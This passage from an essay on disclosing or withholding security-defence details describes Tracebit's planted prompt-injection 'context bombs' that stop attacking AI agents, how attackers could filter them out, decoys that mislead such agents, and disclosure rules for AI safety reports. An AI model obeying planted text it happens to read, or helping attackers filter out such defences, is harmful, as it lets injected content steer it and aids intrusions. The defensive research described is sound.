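| Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| Any of the ten attack routes completed | 91% | 15% |

The best attacker, Claude Opus 4.8, gained full administrator access in 93% of the plain runs and in none of the runs with decoys containing the planted text. These are large effects, and they probably reflect a real weakness in the agents, but Tracebit has a commercial interest in them. Tracebit's *Deception vs Autonomous AI Attackers* calls offensive AI agents "an existential threat to a company like Tracebit", and the company was offering the new decoys to customers within days of the study. The plain account also had no decoys, so the figures combine the effect of the text with any effect of the decoy. A third group with an ordinary decoy would have separated the two.

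#### Publishing the text

Tracebit put its texts on GitHub for anyone to use. The agents in its test had no information about the decoys in either condition, so the results don't show how well the texts work against someone who has read them. The general idea was already public, since *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, had described decoys and traps that exploit the weaknesses of attacking agents.

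An attacker could have the program that runs the agent delete any text matching the published list before the model sees it, which is simple for exact copies. Tracebit stores the text in base64, a standard encoding that makes it look like gibberish to a colleague. Models still decoded it and set off their safeguards about 90% of the time, but the attacker's filter can decode it too.

Keeping the texts private would probably not delay attackers for long. The first time a planted text like Tracebit's works, the agent stops, and the attacker can find the text by looking up the last thing the agent read. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) predicted that attackers would do this and "just add filters". ICML's phrases were harder to notice because nothing unusual happened when a chatbot included them, and the reviewer learned of it only after submitting the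 review.

No published account up to December 2026 seems to describe an attacker filtering out the texts, though attackers have little reason to disclose it. The recorded failures have other causes. Schneier noted that the trick works only on agents with safeguards. In September, Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* reported that the original texts had failed against Qwen3.8-27B, a model anyone can download. They failed on both the ordinary version and one that another company had altered to make refusals less likely, so the alteration did not cause the failure. Tracebit then wrote a new text that tells the agent to halt, and it stopped both versions in initial tests.

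Defenders can therefore replace the text, but it makes a poor key because finding a replacement takes research and the new text has to work on the attacker's model. Some replacement will probably keep working as long as models obey text they happen to read. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that this weakness may never be properly fixed, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*.

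#### Stronger agents and false trails

In October, Tracebit tested nine more techniques (*Making attacking agents pay*, 2026). Most are meant to mislead an agent without triggering a refusal. One leaves encrypted files that take a long time to crack, and another plants a fake security report that labels the real targets as decoys. The study covers 773 runs with seven models. It leaves out runs that ended in a refusal or a block by the provider, so its results don't depend on the safeguards that the July texts used.

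With all nine techniques in place, the average number of objectives an agent completed fell from 2.48 to 0.23, which is the 91% reduction that Townsend (2026) reports in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*. An owner may care more about whether the attacker achieves anything at all. The share of runs in which agents completed at least one objective fell from 99% (70 of 71) with ordinary decoys to 19% (13 of 70) with the full set.

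Eight of those 13 successes came from GPT-6 Astra, in ten runs. The techniques raised its average time per run from 9 minutes to 81, and the cost from $5.55 to $21.77. Four other models never succeeded in 40 runs. Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive, and expects its research to end up in the training data for new models. If it does, publication would gradually weaken the techniques even if no attacker wrote a filter. Tracebit's fuller account, *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, mentions that one agent recognised a decoy service as effectively endless. Astra reached its objectives sooner when the fake report was there.

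Publicity could also help defenders. In an earlier test with ten models, telling the agents that they might face deception cut the rate of full compromise from 20% to 3%, according to Tracebit's *Context Bomb Canaries and AI Posture*. Cox (2026) objects in *Context bombs* that defenders can't use this, because they don't write the attacker's prompts. But a model that has learned from its training data that companies plant decoys might be wary without any prompt. The fake report relies on the same wariness, and by itself it cut successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 in the four models most susceptible to it. It is not yet known whether training on published research would make agents more timid or just better at recognising fakes.

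### What was secret, and from whom

Most of these defenders hid less than their critics supposed, and the hidden part was seldom the one that caught people.

| Case | What anyone could learn | What stayed hidden, and from whom | Did hiding it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | The method | Each paper's phrases, from reviewers who didn't inspect the file | Yes, against careless reviewers only |
| NeurIPS | The general technique, and later the phrases | The scheme itself, from reviewers at the start | Unknown, and it misled at least one reviewer |
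| awesome-mcp-servers | The whole note | The maintainer's purpose, from agents and their owners | Possibly, since the false offer may have attracted agents |
| Ghostty | The whole trap | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Tracebit | The July texts | Which stored secrets are decoys, from intruders | Almost certainly |

Ghostty's trap is the clearest case of one that works without secrecy, though there is no count of how many people it catches or misses. At ICML, the text had to be invisible on the page because a reviewer who saw it would have deleted the phrases. Hiding it from casual readers still worked after the method was published because so many reviewers read casually.

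Tracebit's decoys depend on a different secret, their location. Suppose an account holds 21 stored passwords, one of them a decoy, and an intruder reads five at random. The chance of hitting the decoy is about 24%, rising to 100% if the intruder reads them all. An intruder who knows which one is the decoy can avoid it every time, and then the owner gets no alarm and the planted text has no effect. In the July tests, every agent that completed an attack route had set off the alarm along the way.

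There are only a few places to put a decoy, and an intruder learns its location by running into it, but the owner can move it far more easily than they can invent a new text that stops the latest models. The owner also has to keep the location from leaking through their own tools. Tracebit offers a configuration for keeping a company's approved agents away from its decoys. If that configuration identifies the decoys, an intruder who gets hold of an engineer's laptop could read it and avoid them too.

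## What developers and researchers disclose and withhold

Few owners publish everything about a defence or nothing at all. Yang and colleagues released all of SkillGate's patterns, and Tracebit put its July texts online. ICML explained its method but left each paper's phrases hidden in the PDF. Owners can disclose only part of a defence by delaying publication, showing the details to a few vetted people, publishing a summary with parts removed, or publishing the method and keeping one replaceable value private. These choices differ in who can check the defence and who could misuse the details.

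### Between everything and nothing

Delaying publication works when the details go out of date. A bank that changes its alert thresholds every year could publish the old ones so that outsiders could judge whether those thresholds had flagged the right customers. Launderers would learn little unless the new thresholds resembled the old ones. A bank that kept the same thresholds would only postpone the harm by waiting a year to publish them.

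Vetted testers can check a secret detail while it is still in use. In October 2026, Anthropic gave researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, employee-level access to its internal systems, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). But each additional tester could leak the detail. If each of 20 testers has an independent 1% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

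Testers also need permission to talk about what they find. The manufacturers who could read TETRA's secret ciphers had signed non-disclosure agreements, so their access did not lead to a public warning about TEA1.

Companies restrict access to dangerous capabilities in a similar way. OpenAI said in September that it would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This controls who can use the capabilities but doesn't necessarily let anyone inspect the safeguards around them.

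| Choice | Who can check the defence | Who could misuse the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Anyone | Anyone |
| Delay publication | Staff at first, then anyone | Anyone, once it is public, if the owner still uses it |
| Give access to vetted testers | The testers | A tester who leaks it, or someone who steals it from them |
| Publish a summary with redactions | Anyone, but only the part that remains | Few people, unless the summary gives the detail away |
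| Publish the method and keep a value private | Anyone, except for the value | Someone who steals the value, until the owner replaces it |

Outsiders get nearly everything they need only when the sole secret is a random key. A key contains no reasoning to criticise, although reviewers may still want to know how its owner generates and stores it. A redacted summary is much less satisfactory because the missing passage may contain a mistake.

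### Flaws and working defences

Disclosing a defence poses a different problem from disclosing a flaw, though people often discuss them as the same one. Knowledge of a flaw is mostly harmless once users have installed a fix, but a detection rule can lose its value when attackers read it, even though there is nothing to fix.

Security researchers have an established procedure for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the finder publishes the details later. Until then, only the finder and the maker can check the report. After publication, other researchers can test whether the fix works and look for similar mistakes elsewhere.

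The procedure needs a deadline because a maker who could keep a flaw secret indefinitely would have little reason to hurry. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between finders and makers, has long used 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If the maker releases a fix within that time, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. If there is no fix by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway, though it can allow up to 14 more days when a fix is nearly ready. The deadline is seven days for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

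In July 2025 Project Zero kept these deadlines and began a trial of telling the public sooner that a flaw exists. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the product, its maker, the report date and the deadline, but gives no technical details. The team was worried about products that contain other companies' software, because a component's maker may have a fix ready for months before the companies that use the component pass it on to their customers. An early notice gives those companies a reason to ask the maker about a fix.

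A skilled attacker can compare the repaired program with the old one and see what changed, so withholding the details for an extra 30 days helps mainly against less skilled attackers. The faster attackers can make that comparison, with or without AI, the less protection the delay provides.

A 90-day delay before publication is long enough to fix some scanner flaws but not others. If a researcher finds that a scanner skips files above a certain size, the owner can fix this within 90 days, and the researcher can then publish the flaw. If the researcher finds that rewording a skill gets it past a list of suspicious phrases, the owner may add the new wording to the list and still be vulnerable to the next rewording after 90 days. The researcher could sensibly publish how often the rewording worked, so that customers can judge the scanner, and give the reworded skills only to people who build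 or test scanners.

### A flaw in the mathematics

Coordinated disclosure relies on somebody being able to repair the flaw. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. Because the problem lies in the mathematics itself, no single company can issue a fix. Users have to move to post-quantum ciphers, which are designed to resist quantum computers and do not share the weaknesses.

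The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They gave no separate reason for withholding the dates, but another laboratory might use them to estimate how capable a model has to be to find the same weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, a move that had been several years away.

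Outsiders therefore have to take the discovery on trust, though a British government official has also vouched for it. The US National Security Agency briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and said it posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). His assessment is better than a company's word alone, but nobody outside the briefed group can examine the reasoning behind either judgement.

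Anthropic had been far more open in July, when it described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put none at risk. Publication also let other people check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that the HAWK attack is easy to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is harder to check because, although a computer can verify a formal proof, experts still have to read the theorem and decide whether it states the intended claim.

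Someone who withholds a result can still prove later that they had it. They can publish a hash of their written report now and the report itself in a few years. Anyone can then check that the two match, which shows that they had the report when they published the hash. Until the report is released, however, others can't use the hash to check whether the result is correct.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to respond. But Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or "a handful of AI laboratories". She co-founded a company that sells encryption products,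 so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but the joint statement supports her point. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately within a few months, and a third could do the same without a leak from either.

If so, the secrecy provides a delay of unknown length, which is still useful if organisations use the time to change their ciphers. The companies also had to reveal something to persuade anyone to act, and rival researchers learn from even a brief warning that there is something to find.

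### Known techniques and Exemption 7(E)

American judges regularly decide whether an agency may withhold the details of a technique the public already knows about. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but it has nine exemptions that allow agencies to withhold them. Exemption 7(E) covers records compiled for law enforcement that would disclose "techniques and procedures" for investigations or prosecutions, or guidelines whose release could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law.

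Appeals courts disagree about whether an agency must show a risk of circumvention to withhold a technique, or only to withhold guidelines. The Second Circuit, in New York, decided in 2010 that the requirement applies only to guidelines. The District of Columbia Circuit, which hears many of these cases, applies it to both.

An agency generally can't use the exemption for a technique that the public already knows. In *Rosenfeld v. Department of Justice* (1995), the journalist Seth Rosenfeld asked for FBI files on protests at the University of California, Berkeley. The FBI wanted to hide its use of a pretext phone call, in which the caller pretends to be somebody else. The Ninth Circuit ordered it to release the information because the public knew about such calls. The government had argued that the real technique was using a particular person's identity as the pretext. The judges replied that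 this reasoning would let an agency hide any practice, however obvious, by describing each use as a separate technique.

In *Blackwell v. FBI* (2011), by contrast, the court let the agency withhold details. Roger Blackwell, who had been convicted of insider trading, wanted the FBI's records of his case. The FBI withheld details of how it had examined computers, and of how it obtained and arranged information from ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data. The public already knew that the FBI examines suspects' computers and that ChoicePoint existed, but the District of Columbia Circuit accepted that the particulars were not public and that criminals could use them to avoid detection. It called the exemption a "relatively low bar" because the agency only has to show logically how disclosure might create a risk of circumvention, not prove that anyone would take advantage of it.

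These decisions are consistent if the test is what a lawbreaker would learn from the detail beyond what the technique's name already reveals. A criminal learns nothing new from hearing that the FBI once telephoned someone under a false name, but might learn something from knowing which parts of a computer its examiners search. The Ninth Circuit drew a similar line in *Hamdan v. Department of Justice* (2015), where it allowed the FBI to withhold specific means of carrying out surveillance and credit searches, even though people know that it does both. By the same reasoning, the owner of a skill scanner would have no case for hiding that it looks for password theft, but would have a reasonable case for hiding the patterns it uses.

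The Act binds only federal agencies, but two of its rules would suit private owners too. An agency that withholds part of a record must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part. A judge can also read the withheld passages in private, so the agency does not make the final decision on what stays secret.

A judge in such a case decides only whether disclosure carries a risk, so a useless profile for selecting airline passengers could qualify for the exemption as easily as an excellent one. Since 2016, agencies have also had to foresee actual harm from disclosure, which makes it harder to withhold records out of habit, but they still don't have to measure how much protection secrecy adds.

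### What AI developers may redact

AI developers face similar rules about their own safety documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a report when they release a new model of this size. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

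A developer can redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

SB 53 does not require developers to send that information to the state automatically. The largest developers must, however, send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, every three months by default, of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. Citizens can't obtain those summaries under the state's public records law.

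Regulators get more information under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its chapter on safety and security must give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model that could pose large-scale risks, without redactions except where national security law requires them. Developers must also keep detailed technical records for at least ten years and provide them on request.

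The public gets less information under the code. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only to the extent needed to assess or reduce those risks. They can leave out anything that would undermine a safety measure or reveal sensitive commercial information. A model report summary should still describe, in general terms, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards.

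A European regulator can compare a redacted passage with the original, while a Californian citizen can read a short explanation of why a passage was redacted. A good rule would require both. Neither set of rules limits redactions to details that would help someone get past a safeguard, and trade secrets can cover a lot of information that wouldn't interest an attacker.

### What outsiders lose

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Swire separates this kind of reason from security, although a company that fears a race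 between developers would say the two overlap.

METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know where the gaps are but can't fill them. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it, so it would have been useful for more people to examine it.

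METR and Anthropic also disagreed on one conclusion. METR had a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and much other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without access to the non-public material, readers can see the disagreement but cannot judge all the evidence behind it.

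*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in October, using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither.

The system worked only because Anthropic chose to show private material to METR, an independent group, and then let METR's disagreement appear in public. A company that expected an unfavourable review could decline to share anything, and the public would see the same redacted report either way. Redactions are also not a random sample of a document, because companies have reasons to remove both dangerous and embarrassing material. The justification printed beside a redaction may fit either kind.

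A short statement about what is missing has little downside. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Evaluators can also describe the redactions in someone else's document. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers read the full report and summarized what the public version would leave out.

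Anthropic has tried using AI for this check as well. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the August report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The check took 24 minutes. A model can read far more internal messages than a visiting evaluator, and could help find omissions. But Anthropic trained the model, ran the check and published the result, so the check does not replace an outside reader.

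### A disclosure decision for a scanner team

Suppose a small team is about to release a scanner for instruction files such as AGENTS.md and SKILL.md. Customers will download it and run it on their own machines. The scanner has 500 rules, 400 based on published attacks and 100 on attacks the team discovered itself. An AI judge reviews whatever the rules flag. Most of the team's decisions about what to disclose are easy.

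| Detail | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General method and test results | Publish | Customers need them to compare scanners |
| The 400 rules from published attacks | Publish | Attackers can read the same research |
| The judge's instructions and threshold | Publish | Anyone who downloads the scanner can find them |
| A size limit above which the scanner skips text | Fix first, then publish | It is a flaw, and the team can block any file it can't read in full |
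| The private key that signs rule updates | Keep secret | Reviewers don't need it, and the team can replace it |
| Test files that got past the scanner | Share with vetted researchers and other scanner makers | They may also get past other scanners |

The 100 new rules are harder to keep secret because the team can't hide them inside a program that it gives to strangers. The team would have to run them on its own server, and customers would have to send it their instruction files, some of which describe private projects. The team could make this optional, but anyone who declined would lose the protection of the new rules.

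Before accepting that drawback, the team should measure how much protection secrecy adds. It could hire two groups of equally skilled testers, show the new rules to only one group, and have each group write 100 malicious files, with the same number of attempts against the scanner. Suppose the scanner catches 60 files from the group that hasn't read the rules and 45 from the group that has. Secrecy then appears to add 15 percentage points to the catch rate. With only 100 files in each group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 29 points, so a larger test would be worth paying for if the decision is close.

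The team also needs to estimate how long the benefit would last. Suppose its customers receive 1,000 malicious files a month from attackers who study the scanner. If hiding the rules raises the detection rate by 15 percentage points, the scanner catches 150 more of these files each month. If attackers take three months to learn the rules from the scanner's verdicts, it catches 450 more files in total.

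Publishing also has benefits, but they arrive later. Suppose outsiders who read the rules suggest improvements that let the scanner catch another 50 files a month from the fourth month after publication. If the team publishes on the first day, these improvements make up for the 450 lost files by the end of the first year, and after that publishing is ahead of permanent secrecy. If nobody reads the rules, publishing never makes up for the loss. A little-known project should probably assume that few people will read its rules.

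Holding the rules back for three months and then publishing them does better than either. The team keeps the 450 files but forgoes 150 because the outside improvements start three months later, which leaves it 300 files ahead of immediate publication. It can treat each later batch of rules the same way. During the three months, a few vetted testers should have access to the rules and permission to say publicly whether they work.

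The team should tell customers that it is withholding 100 rules, why, and when it will publish them. It should also give the scanner's recall with and without those rules. If recall is 82% with them and 74% without, customers can see how much protection they could lose if the rules leaked.

For flaws that other people find, the team can accept a 90-day deadline and promise not to take legal action against anyone who tests the scanner in good faith. The promise needs to be explicit because Hall and colleagues found terms forbidding such tests even in some programmes that pay for reports.

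Three months is a guess, so the team should repeat the two-group test before it publishes. This time, the group without the rules should see every verdict the scanner has given since its release. If the two groups now do equally well, keeping the rules secret no longer helps, and the team can publish them on schedule. If the gap is still 15 points, the team has good reason to wait another three months and should tell its customers the new date.
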